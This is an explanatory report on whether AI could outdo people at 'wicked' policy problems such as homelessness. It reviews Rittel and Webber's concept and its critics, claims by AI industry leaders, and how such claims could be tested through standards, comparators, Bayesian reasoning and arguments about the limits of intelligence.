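# Will AI surpass people at wicked problems? The claims, and the evidence that would support or refute them

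## What makes a problem wicked

A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, no point at which the work is finished and no correct answer, and each attempt to solve it has lasting effects on people. Homelessness and climate policy are standard examples. A tame problem, such as proving a theorem or solving a chess position, may be extremely hard, but its goal is fixed and people can recognise a correct solution. The distinction comes from Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at the University of California, Berkeley. Their 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, claimed that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail" because science had developed to deal with tame problems. They used "wicked" to mean malignant or tricky, not evil.

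Some leaders of AI companies now expect AI to outdo the best people in nearly every field. Whether that could include homelessness or climate policy depends first on how those problems differ from chess.

### A city with people sleeping on its streets

A city council might have money for one large programme to reduce the number of people sleeping on its streets, and ask its staff for a plan. Their task differs from finding checkmate in five moves, which Rittel and Webber gave as an example of a tame problem. The chess player knows before starting what checkmate is, and the rules fix which moves are legal. The player can think through a wrong line without consequence, and anybody who knows the rules can check the answer. The city's staff have none of these advantages, and Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems that explain why.

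The properties on this list are easier to remember when grouped by the source of the difficulty. *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (Levine, 2026) names three sources: the difficulty of getting knowledge, the need for moral choices, and responsibility towards the people whom a decision affects. Levine, a professor of citizenship and public affairs at Tufts University, does not assign every property to a source. A few could go under two, but most fit easily under one.

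Four of the ten are mainly about missing knowledge. Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another problem. People lose their homes after leaving prison or hospital, after a benefit stops, after a rent rise or after family violence, and a different part of government deals with each of these. There is no complete list of possible solutions, so the staff may compare shelters with rent subsidies and never think of the measure that would have worked better. Each wicked problem is also essentially unique. A programme that did well in a city with empty flats may fail in a city without them, and the staff may find out only afterwards which difference mattered.

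The remaining gap in knowledge is that no test of a solution is immediate or final. Suppose the number of people on the streets falls by a fifth in the programme's first winter. The programme's effects will continue for years, and some may undo the gain. Good services might, for instance, attract people from other towns. *San Francisco Faces a Wicked Problem*, from the Arkansas public education service UACES, raised this possibility and cited a survey from the late 2010s in which 31% of homeless people in San Francisco said they had become homeless somewhere else. The figure does not show that services drew them there, because they had moved for various reasons. A city that saw such a figure in its own survey would not know whether its own programme or its neighbours' programmes were failing.

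Four more properties come from conflicting values. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. With homelessness, the problem may be blocked doorways to a shop owner, untreated mental illness to a nurse, a shortage of homes to a housing economist, and the police to a man in a tent. People can explain the same facts in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines what kind of solution they look for. Rittel and Webber list this as a separate property. More data can narrow the choice of explanation, but all four people could be partly right and still want different things from the council.

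Solutions to wicked problems are therefore good or bad, not true or false like solutions to tame ones. Clearing a camp may be good for the street and bad for the people who lived in the camp, and no fact about the camp settles how to weigh one against the other. Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule, such as checkmate in chess, that shows when the work is finished. *“Wicked” Problems*, by the Northwestern University research group NNSI, asks whether homelessness would be solved by more shelters, by affordable housing, or by housing together with health screening and counselling, and whether anyone can ever end it. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

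How serious this second difficulty is depends on whether value questions have correct answers, which philosophers have not settled. If such answers exist, disagreement about values is another gap in knowledge, and a good enough reasoner could close it. A utilitarian, who holds that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, could in principle leave the calculation to a computer. Levine doubts this view, partly because philosophers have not agreed on which rule to calculate with, and partly because good moral judgement seems to involve considering a school or a market as a whole, whereas a formula would add up separate variables. Whether or not correct answers exist, the council has a practical problem, because the shop owner and the man in the tent could still disagree with a correct answer.

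The last two properties concern responsibility. The first is that every solution is a "one-shot operation", because each attempt counts. Once the city has built a shelter for 300 people, it stands for decades, and a family that gave up its old flat for a place in a failed scheme cannot go back. This is partly a problem of knowledge, since it removes the chance to learn by trial and error. The second is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Nobody blames scientists for publishing a hypothesis that others later refute, but planners are answerable to the people who live with the results. Levine adds legitimacy, by which he means the right or standing to decide. An outsider with perfect information and excellent values would still lack it, just as a visitor from abroad has no vote in the city's elections.

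### Where the idea came from

Rittel first presented his list, as ten differences between scientific and social problems, at a Berkeley seminar in 1967. The systems theorist C. West Churchman had organised the seminar to explore what cities could learn from the management of the space programme. That December, Churchman (1967) reported Rittel's definition in *Wicked Problems*, a two-page editorial in *Management Science*. The definition covered social problems that are ill-formulated, with confusing information, many clients and decision makers whose values conflict, and effects that nobody can follow through the whole system. Churchman credited Rittel with the name, but according to a later recollection of the seminar, Churchman himself supplied the word in reply to Rittel's talk.

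Most of the editorial is about a moral worry Churchman had about his own field, operations research, which uses mathematical models to improve management decisions. He wrote that its practitioners carve off a piece of a wicked problem, find a rational and feasible solution to that piece, and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. For the city, the piece might be a program that assigns people to shelter beds so that as few as possible are empty each night. Churchman said that such work tames only the growl, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He proposed the principle that whoever tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong.

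Taken literally, the principle would condemn a soup kitchen, and Churchman knew that his colleagues would find it ridiculous. Their natural defence is that the analyst can honestly tell the manager that the beds are in order and that homelessness is as bad as ever. Churchman thought this defence weak, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control, whatever the analyst says. Someone can reject the principle and still accept that a good answer to the tame part of a problem can mislead people about the rest, even when nobody lies.

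Rittel and Webber presented an early version of their paper to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969 and published it in 1973. They criticized a then-popular ideal of planning as a continuous process that would search out goals, forecast changes, invent strategies, simulate their consequences, monitor the public's condition and feed the errors back in. They thought such a system was unattainable and questioned whether it was desirable. Levine, who quotes the passage, remarks that many people today imagine that AI works this way, or will. The paper did not draw more than 100 citations in a single year until 2008, according to the database Scopus, but by 2021 the total had passed 7,000.

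### Ill-structured problems and wicked learning environments

Two other ideas are easy to mistake for this one. The first is the ill-structured problem, which Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote about in 1973, the same year as Rittel and Webber. Simon said that a well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for a proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features at the start. His example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes are loose, and the architect adds structure step by step, settling the overall plan, then the rooms, then the heating, until the work has become a series of smaller, fairly well-structured problems. Simon saw no sharp border between the two kinds of problem, and he thought a computer program could work in much the same way as the architect.

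His architect has one client, or at least clients who can agree. If the architect proposes a courtyard, the family says yes or no, and the design moves on. When the city's staff decide to treat homelessness as a shortage of homes, they are also adding structure, but the shop owner and the nurse haven't agreed to it. An ill-structured problem becomes manageable once somebody competent has structured it, but in a wicked problem people disagree about what that structure should be.

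The psychologist Robin Hogarth used "wicked" in another sense, to describe conditions under which people learn from experience. In a kind learning environment, feedback is quick and accurate, as it is for a tennis player who sees where the ball lands, while in a wicked one it is late, missing or misleading. Hogarth's best-known illustration is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for detecting typhoid before the symptoms showed. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and gave many of them the disease, which then seemed to confirm his diagnoses.

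The city's staff also learn in a wicked environment. After the police clear a camp, the staff see an empty pavement the next morning, but they may find out where the people went only a year later, or never. A problem can be tame in Rittel's sense even when the learning environment is wicked in Hogarth's, as the physician's diagnosis was. A patient either has typhoid or does not, and clean hands and honest records would have corrected the physician's mistake. With better records, the city's staff could learn where people went after the camp closed, but they would still have to judge whether closing it was worth it. An AI system that learns well from feedback might therefore gain a great deal from better records without coming any closer to settling the argument about the camp.

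### Objections to the concept

In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos argue that the term "wicked" should be dropped and that Rittel and Webber compared social policy with a caricature of science. The "science" in Rittel and Webber's paper is a simplified model of engineering, in which problems are well defined, the possible solutions form a list, and an algorithm stops when it finds the right one. Much natural science doesn't work this way. Arrhenius and Roussos point to climate researchers who estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The question is technical, but the modelling choices have large political consequences, and disagreements among the modellers take on some of the complexity of a social dispute.

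They also accuse Rittel and Webber of ignoring social science, both as it stood in 1973 and as it has developed since. They cite Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on ways to reduce poverty. A field experiment tests a policy or program on some people or villages but not others, usually chosen at random, and compares the results. Such experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that planners cannot learn by experiment.

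The objection shows that Rittel and Webber overstated their case about science. It weakens several of the properties that concern knowledge, but barely affects those that concern values. Suppose that the city has 400 subsidised flats and 900 applicants. It can draw lots, follow winners and losers for two years, and learn how much a flat changes a person's chance of ending up back on the street. That is good evidence about this city, and if other cities do the same and get similar results, the problem begins to look less unique too. But the results would not resolve disagreement about whether the flats should go to the people who have been outside longest, to families with children, or to those whose emergency care costs the hospitals most.

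Arrhenius and Roussos also object to the list itself, which they call a hodgepodge. Some items are truisms, some hold for any decision, and several are so vague that they could make every social problem wicked or almost none, depending on how broadly they are read. Later scholars have tried to shorten or repair the definition, and many of their versions have hundreds of citations, so what someone means by "wicked" depends on which version they have in mind. Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that the word is a dramatic label with no clear conditions for its use.

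Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, also reject the concept and propose "problematicity" in its place. They attribute a problem's difficulty to the political distance between the people asking about it, which includes differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. In their view, problematicity is high only when the parties explicitly keep wide distances between them, so that they cannot reach even partial answers. Suppose two cities have the same number of people living on the streets and the same rents. In one, the council and the residents disagree about homelessness but agree on where to put the first fifty beds. In the other, each side refuses to discuss beds until the other accepts its view of the whole problem. Rittel and Webber's list hardly distinguishes these cities, but for Turnbull and Hoppe the second has a much harder problem, which requires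 skill in opening and closing smaller questions until people can act on some of them.

### Wickedness by degrees

A milder response is to keep the word "wicked" but drop the sharp line between wicked and tame problems. In the conference version of *Wicked and less wicked problems*, John Alford and Brian Head object to "totalising", or treating such problems as solid masses of complexity that defy both definition and solution. Problems vary in how wicked they are, along more than one dimension. One is how complex the problem is and how incomplete or contested the knowledge about it is. Another is how much the interests and values of the people and institutions involved differ. A city might know a good deal about what keeps people housed but be bitterly divided over paying for it, while another might be united but know little about what works. The published paper (Alford and Head, 2017) uses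 a typology of this kind to suggest which sorts of collaboration suit which sorts of problem.

Ronald Heifetz, who taught leadership at Harvard, proposed a simpler scale in 1994. At the easy end, people agree on both the problem and the solution, and experts can handle it. In the middle, they agree on the problem but are unsure what would help, so more people have to help find out. At the hard end, both the problem and the solution are uncertain. Homelessness can fall at different points on this scale, depending on which part of it is considered. Most people would agree that nobody should freeze to death on the street, and the ways to prevent it are well known. Far fewer agree on what a city owes someone who turns down a place in a shelter.

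More research may not make a problem less wicked. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined three disputes in which scientific knowledge is central: climate change, genetically modified food, and hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. They argue that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information decision makers have, and that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve such a problem. Because the cases were picked for their controversy, they cannot be used to estimate how often information settles a dispute. But they show that a dispute can continue despite a large body of research, so a better-informed adviser, human or artificial, may not be able to end it.

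Hoppe does not accept that treating wickedness as a matter of degree saves the concept. He thinks difficulty comes from how the political actors behave, and that a scale still treats it as a feature of the problem. This disagreement makes less practical difference than one might expect, because Alford and Head also count the distance between the parties as one of the things that make a problem more or less wicked.

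Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having every attribute on the original list. In a pilot for this work, experts had rated environmental problems no worse than social ones, with both at around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, although climate change is the textbook case of a wicked problem. These ratings are perceptions, and the experts had no agreed rule for deciding, for example, when a problem counts as unique, so the survey cannot prove that fully wicked problems are rare. It is still evidence against using "wicked" as a yes-or-no category. Peters and Tarpey conclude that the concept is a poor tool for sorting problems strictly, but that looking at which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it.

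### What a test has to name

The same advice applies to claims about whether AI can handle wicked problems. A claim about "wicked problems" in general is too vague to check. It has to specify the problem and which of the ten properties that problem has in the form given to the AI.

This report uses four terms from AI research and testing. A large language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems with each other or with people. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

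Construct validity is particularly difficult for tests of wicked problems, because a scoring rule supplies much of what a wicked problem lacks, including a definition of a good answer and a point at which the task is over. A benchmark about homelessness may therefore be a set of tame problems about homelessness. Such a benchmark can be useful, provided that nobody mistakes it for the whole problem, which was Churchman's worry about the analyst and the shelter beds. The table shows how an ordinary test design can remove each kind of difficulty.

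| Source of difficulty | Properties in the city's case | How a test can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Homelessness is a symptom of other problems; no full list of solutions; each city is unique; no final test of a programme | The task supplies every relevant fact, or offers a list of options with a known result |
| Conflicting values | No agreed formulation; rival explanations; good or bad answers only; no stopping rule | The task states the goal and how to weigh its parts |
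| Responsibility | Every attempt counts; the planner has no right to be wrong | Nobody lives with the answer, and the system may try again |

A test that removes some of these features can still be informative about the others. If a language model predicted more accurately than the city's caseworkers which tenants will lose their flats within a year, that would be a useful result about missing knowledge, though the question becomes tame once the year is over and the predictions can be checked. It would give little reason to expect that shop owners, nurses and people in the shelters would accept an agent's plan for new housing more often than one from the city's planners. Testing that would provide evidence about conflicting values.

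Alford and Head argue that "solving" a wicked problem is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that people instead make progress on such problems or learn to manage them better. No city government has ended homelessness, for example, so a test that required an AI system to end it would hold AI to a standard that people haven't met.

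## What is claimed, and how to make it testable

Several leaders and promoters of AI have said that it will outdo people at nearly everything, but not all of their statements apply to a problem like homelessness. The statements differ in the results promised and in whether they mention politics, values or people's consent.

### The claims

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made one of the most explicit claims in a post on X on 22 November 2026, just after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the obstacle to models greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean the connections between a model and the data, software and equipment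 a job needs; Mint paraphrases it as infrastructure. Wang thought it likely that AI would contribute more to progress than any person in nearly every field, "vastly outperforming the best humans".

Wang based his argument on what had happened two years earlier. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 did extremely well on a mathematics contest whose hardest problems are harder than what most engineers or business people face at work. Models still could not do those people's jobs, because the models lacked knowledge and context. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". Work on the other gaps then brought large gains in programming and cybersecurity, and Wang expects the same in other fields.

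The fields he lists are AI research, biology, weapons and economics, so "every field" could mean every field of research, or it could include running a city's homelessness programme. Know-how and experimentation fill in missing knowledge, and none of his three gaps is a conflict of values. He does raise values later in the post, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", but he presents this as a choice people must make, not as a limit on how well AI could do.

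Elon Musk posted the same day, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological change. Musk was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis by the commentator Liv Boeree, and according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he named no model and offered no specific evidence. His claim can't be tested because it doesn't specify a task or whom AI is supposed to surpass.

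Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, and the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a bigger and more detailed promise earlier in 2026. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) counts both men as part of the "abundance movement", a loose collective that includes technologists, founders and investors. *Solve Everything* (Diamandis and Wissner-Gross, 2026) sets out a plan to aim AI at "every problem that has ever made human life short, expensive, or unfair" and to solve them all within a decade. They think every field climbs six levels. At the lowest, "The Muddle", nobody agrees on the rules, and at the highest, "Solved", the service is as dull and dependable as tap water. A field moves up through a "Targeting System", a clear measure of success that is hard to cheat, with payment for whoever meets it. Money and computing power then go to the target until somebody hits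 it. Climate, food and energy come last, between 2032 and 2035.

Their lowest level is close to what Rittel and Webber meant by a problem without an agreed formulation. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross think a field can leave this level, and they blame bureaucracy and "scarcity-minded institutions" for keeping fields there. Suppose the city's target is the number of people found sleeping outside on one night in January. The city could hit it by housing people or by driving them across the city line. Either way, the measure could reach "Solved" while the shop owner and the man in the tent still disagreed about whether the target was right.

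Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been more sweeping about climate and disease. In *The Intelligence Age*, posted on 23 September 2024, he counted "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace (quoted by PC Gamer; the post was covered the same day in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way*, 2024). In another post, also quoted by PC Gamer, he imagined "a world where we cure all diseases". *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) mentions politics only in brackets: "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". Much of the city's difficulty would lie in achieving that good governance.

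At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that superintelligence could eventually run a major company better than any executive, according to Outlook Business' *More of the World's Intellectual Capacity Could Reside in Data Centres*. He also warned against letting one company or country control the technology, and CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) quotes him rejecting "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". His point is about consent to who controls AI, which is a separate matter from whether a city's residents would accept its advice.

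Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken in more general terms. In February 2026 he predicted "radical abundance" after a turbulent decade (Lichtenberg, 2026). That July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, was probably a few years away. He expected it to be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented if people built and deployed it responsibly. Like Altman's warning, his main proposal was about governing AI. He called for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

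Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives human obstacles more weight than any of the others, and he is much surer about disease than about poverty. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and asked what it would achieve within five to ten years. He guessed that it would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology, enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and eliminate most cancer. In a 2026 World Economic Forum podcast, he still said that AI "will help us cure cancer".

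He wrote, "I am not as confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth", and pointed to corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust treatments that work. He doubted that governments would, or should, hand their economic policy to an AI, even to one that could run it. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was growth of 20% a year, half of it from economic decisions made with AI, and he asked how to get their governments to adopt such decisions without losing the right to decide for themselves. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, although he suggested that it might help citizens find common ground.

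His view of climate change falls between the two. He accepted that technology is not the only obstacle, but expected AI-assisted research to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections would no longer matter. Cleverness could thus help with a conflict of values by removing the need to choose. If someone found a way to build flats cheaply enough for the city to house all 900 applicants instead of 400, nobody would have to decide whether families or the longest homeless should come first. But the shop owner and the nurse could still disagree about the people who turned a flat down.

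The sceptics object to different parts of these claims. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that AI which still cannot drive a car in all conditions is "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (quoted in NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). The futurist Thomas Frey, who admires much of *Solve Everything*, thinks Diamandis and Wissner-Gross are wrong to expect better frameworks to overcome political resistance. Levine doubts that an outsider, even a perfectly informed one, would have the standing to decide for a community.

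### Four meanings of "surpass"

Suppose an AI system and the city's planners each advise the council on its one large programme. The AI could surpass the planners in at least four ways.

Judged quality means that people who know the field prefer the AI's analysis or plan to the human one. This is the easiest standard to test. The council gives the AI and the human planners the same file, removes the names from the two plans and asks people who have run homelessness services to choose. These judges will notice a plan that breaks housing law or leaves out families. They can judge less reliably whether a plan would work, since nobody has tried it.

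Foresight means predicting more accurately what will happen, including what a policy would do. Anyone can check a forecast of next winter's street count by waiting until winter. A forecast of a policy's effect is harder to check, because a council that builds shelters never learns what rent subsidies would have done instead. Allocating the 400 flats by lottery makes such a forecast testable, because anyone can compare the predicted difference between winners and losers with the one that later appears.

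Agreement means that the people affected come to accept a shared way forward, by means they would endorse. If an AI collected signatures by telling the shop owner one thing and the nurse another, or by arguing until people gave in, that would not count as agreement.

The claim about outcomes is that conditions improve more than they would have otherwise. Tests of this claim take the longest and cost the most, and someone must decide in advance which conditions matter. For homelessness, the numbers of tents, deaths and evictions may move in different directions. Choosing a measure assumes an answer to part of the disagreement that makes homelessness a wicked problem, so the result will persuade only people who accept that measure.

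The table gives an invented result for and against the AI on each standard.

| Standard | A result that would support the claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | In 30 of 40 cities, experienced service managers who do not know who wrote what prefer the AI's plan | They prefer the planners' plan at least as often, or lose their preference once both plans are equally long and polished |
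| Foresight | Over many housing lotteries, the AI comes closer than caseworkers to the real gap between winners and losers after two years | Caseworkers come as close, or so does a simple rule such as "the same gap as last time" |
| Agreement | More residents accept a plan after talks run by the AI than after talks run by a professional mediator, and they still accept it six months later, knowing how the AI worked | No more residents accept it, or they withdraw on learning what the AI told other groups |
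| Outcomes | Among 60 cities with equal budgets, the 30 that a lottery assigned to AI plans have fewer people on the streets after three years, with no rise in nearby towns | The two groups of cities do equally well, or people have only moved to the next town |

Success by one standard doesn't guarantee success by another. Managers may admire a plan that fails in its first winter. An AI could predict evictions very well in a city where people can't agree what to do about them. Residents might unite behind a scheme that helps none of the people sleeping outside, and a mayor with emergency powers might reduce the number sleeping outside with a scheme that most residents hate.

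Wang's prediction about progress and the promise in *Solve Everything* are mainly claims about outcomes. Altman's remark about company executives could refer to any of the four standards, because a chief executive has to write plans, predict what competitors will do, win people's support and make money. The proof that impressed Wang meets a fifth standard, correctness, which mathematicians can check line by line but which doesn't apply to wicked problems.

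### Whom the AI has to beat

Most of these claims also don't specify the comparator, meaning whoever the AI is measured against. It might be a layperson, an expert, a team, an institution or people who are themselves using AI. Writing a better housing plan than a resident with a free afternoon is less impressive than outperforming a city's housing department, which has years of records, its own lawyers and staff who know the local landlords. Wang's claim is about the "best humans", so a win over paid volunteers of average ability cannot support it. Time and information matter as well. If the AI received the full case files and the planners received a two-page summary, the result would mostly reflect that difference in information.

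For the council, the most useful comparison is between AI working alone and people using AI. Suppose a panel marks plans out of 100 and gives the planners 60 and the AI 70. The AI has surpassed the planners, but these scores don't show how well the planners would do using the same AI. They might score 80, because they know which landlords will refuse and what the mayor has already promised. The council would then do best to keep its planners and give them the AI. If the planners instead scored 65 because they kept crossing out good advice, they would be making the AI's plan worse, which would be much stronger evidence that AI surpasses people.

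Altman's prediction in *The Gentle Singularity* was about people using AI. He expected experts to remain "much better than novices, as long as they embrace the new tools". The proof that prompted Wang's post also came from a mathematician working with Claude. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that people still chose the goals of AI research and checked its results. Such achievements show what people can do with AI, but not what the AI would have done alone.

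"Alone" also needs a definition when the test measures outcomes. People still have to sign leases and open shelters, so "alone" can only mean that the AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. Few councils could lawfully agree to that, so a trial would probably have to compare planners who must follow the AI's plan with planners who are free to change it.

### How much a result should move a reader

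With the problem, the standard and the comparator filled in, a claim might read: cities that follow an AI system's plan for three years will reduce street homelessness more than cities with the same budget whose planners write the plan with AI to help them. A reader may think this has a 30% chance of being true. How far a new result should change that figure depends on how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount:

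odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks the claim is 30% likely to be true, and the AI's plan then wins an essay comparison, in which experts read both plans and choose one. Such a win might be 90% likely if the claim is true. It might still be 70% likely if the claim is false, because judges tend to like a fluent and thorough plan whether or not it would work. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and the AI would win the comparison in 270 of those cases. It would also win in 490 of the 700 cases where the claim is false. Since 270 of the 760 wins would belong to true claims, a win raises the reader's estimate from 30% to about 36%.

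Suppose that in a field trial in real cities, the AI's plans would come out ahead 80% of the time if the claim were true, allowing for trials that miss a real effect, and only 5% of the time if it were false. Then 240 of the 300 true claims would produce a success, along with 35 of the 700 false ones, so a success should raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to about 87%. The trial is a much better test than the essay comparison because a false claim hardly ever passes it, even though a true claim is also less likely to pass.

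These inputs are illustrative, and a reader can substitute others. Someone who began at 5% would rise to about 6% after the essay win and to about 46% after the trial. The two readers would still disagree, but the trial would have raised both their estimates a lot, while the essay win would have barely changed them.

If the AI lost the essay comparison, the reader who began at 30% should lower their estimate to 12.5%. This is a much bigger change than a win would have caused, because an AI that could do better in the field would seldom lose a comparison of essays. A failed field trial would bring the same reader to about 8%.

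About eleven essay wins would match one successful trial if the wins were independent, but they probably would not be. If judges in one city are swayed by polish, judges in the next city will be too, and the eleventh win may add almost nothing to the first. It would be better to make it harder for a bad plan to win, for instance by having one editor rewrite both plans in the same style. If that cut the chance of a win when the claim is false from 70% to 30%, and left the chance when it is true at 90%, a single essay win would raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 30% to about 56%.

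## Arguments that intelligence is or is not the limit

Until someone runs a field trial, any estimate of the probability that AI will surpass people at wicked problems has to rest on arguments. Most of these concern what limits people's success at such problems. If the limit is intelligence, a more intelligent system should do better than people at reducing homelessness, as AI did at chess. More intelligence may add little if the limit is chance, the pace of construction, conflicting values or the lack of a right to decide.

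### Chance

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give people the wrong idea about AI. Computers far outperform people at chess because people calculate slowly, but that kind of speed matters in few other areas. In many fields, events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "irreducible error" and think people are already close to that limit.

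From this they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The comparison is especially with teams of trained humans, including teams that use simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction needs careful wording, because it is unclear how much to allow for small, well-known human weaknesses, such as impatience or stating probabilities that are too high or too low.

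The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how irreducible error works. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Suppose that, on everything anyone knows in October, there is a 70% chance that a city's street count will rise next winter. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.09 if it rises and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. In general, if the real chance is p and the forecast is q:

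average Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the part of a Brier score that comes from misjudging the probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a team that says 60% averages 0.22, and a perfect AI that says 70% averages 0.21, so the AI could beat the team by only 0.01.

However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an AI system reads every eviction filing in the city, which no team has time to do, and can use them to tell winters with a 95% chance of a rise from winters with a 45% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall chance is still 70%, but the AI's average error is about 0.15. The error of 0.21 was irreducible only for people who hadn't read the filings. Nobody can observe p directly, so we usually find out that people were not at the limit when somebody beats them.

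*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some forecasting error is irreducible, but that there is "no reason to place this at the human level". It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to advance very quickly. The paper doubts that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a city of a million will probably beat the best in a village of a hundred, and because methods improve. It suggests that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters. It also argues that evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting.

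This history is a good reason not to treat today's record as the limit, but it cannot show how much room for improvement is left. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may be little in forecasting, which it calls a well-chosen example. The two sides therefore disagree less on this point than their titles suggest, and forecasting tournaments can test their remaining disagreement.

Irreducible error is a less natural explanation for the second half of the prediction. A shop owner who refuses to give up his lease for nothing has a reason, so his refusal isn't random. An argument for a limit on persuasion would have to show that people guard their interests well. Narayanan and Kapoor usefully point out that in one evaluation of language models, the people the model tried to persuade had nothing to lose, or at most had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Experiments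 on persuasion are evidence about the prediction only if people who give in lose something they want to keep.

### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

The second argument grants that AI may be far more intelligent than people and asks how much that would speed things up. Economists define the marginal return to labour or land as how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei, who supplied much of the argument's vocabulary, proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He lists other factors that may limit progress: data, the speed of the outside world, the predictability of complex systems, physical laws, and what people and their laws allow. A housing programme might be held back by a lack of records showing where people went after the last camp closed, or by lawsuits from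 neighbours.

Suppose the programme takes ten years from the first study to the final evaluation, and two of those years are analysis. If AI makes the analysis instant, the programme still takes eight years, so it is only 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Making the analysis ten times faster already makes the programme 1.22 times as fast, so most of the benefit doesn't require an extremely intelligent AI.

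Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the Manhattan Project as an example in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026). The project gathered some of the best physicists in the world at Los Alamos, but by one historian's calculation the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. If the physicists had worked for free, the bomb would have cost about 4% less. But cost is a poor measure of importance, and Mukunda also cites Robert Oppenheimer's testimony that without scientists there would have been no bomb.

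Mukunda thinks intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. He argues that AI will solve the problems in those fields first and will help less with the problems that remain. Feedback is slower in cancer research because living systems take years to respond. Efforts to reduce homelessness also take years to show results, and people disagree about whether those results are good.

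Drug trials provide better evidence than the Manhattan Project, because researchers know how long trials take and how often they succeed. In an interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Its final-stage trials succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases, because experiments on rats predict well which drugs will work. The trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two candidate osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

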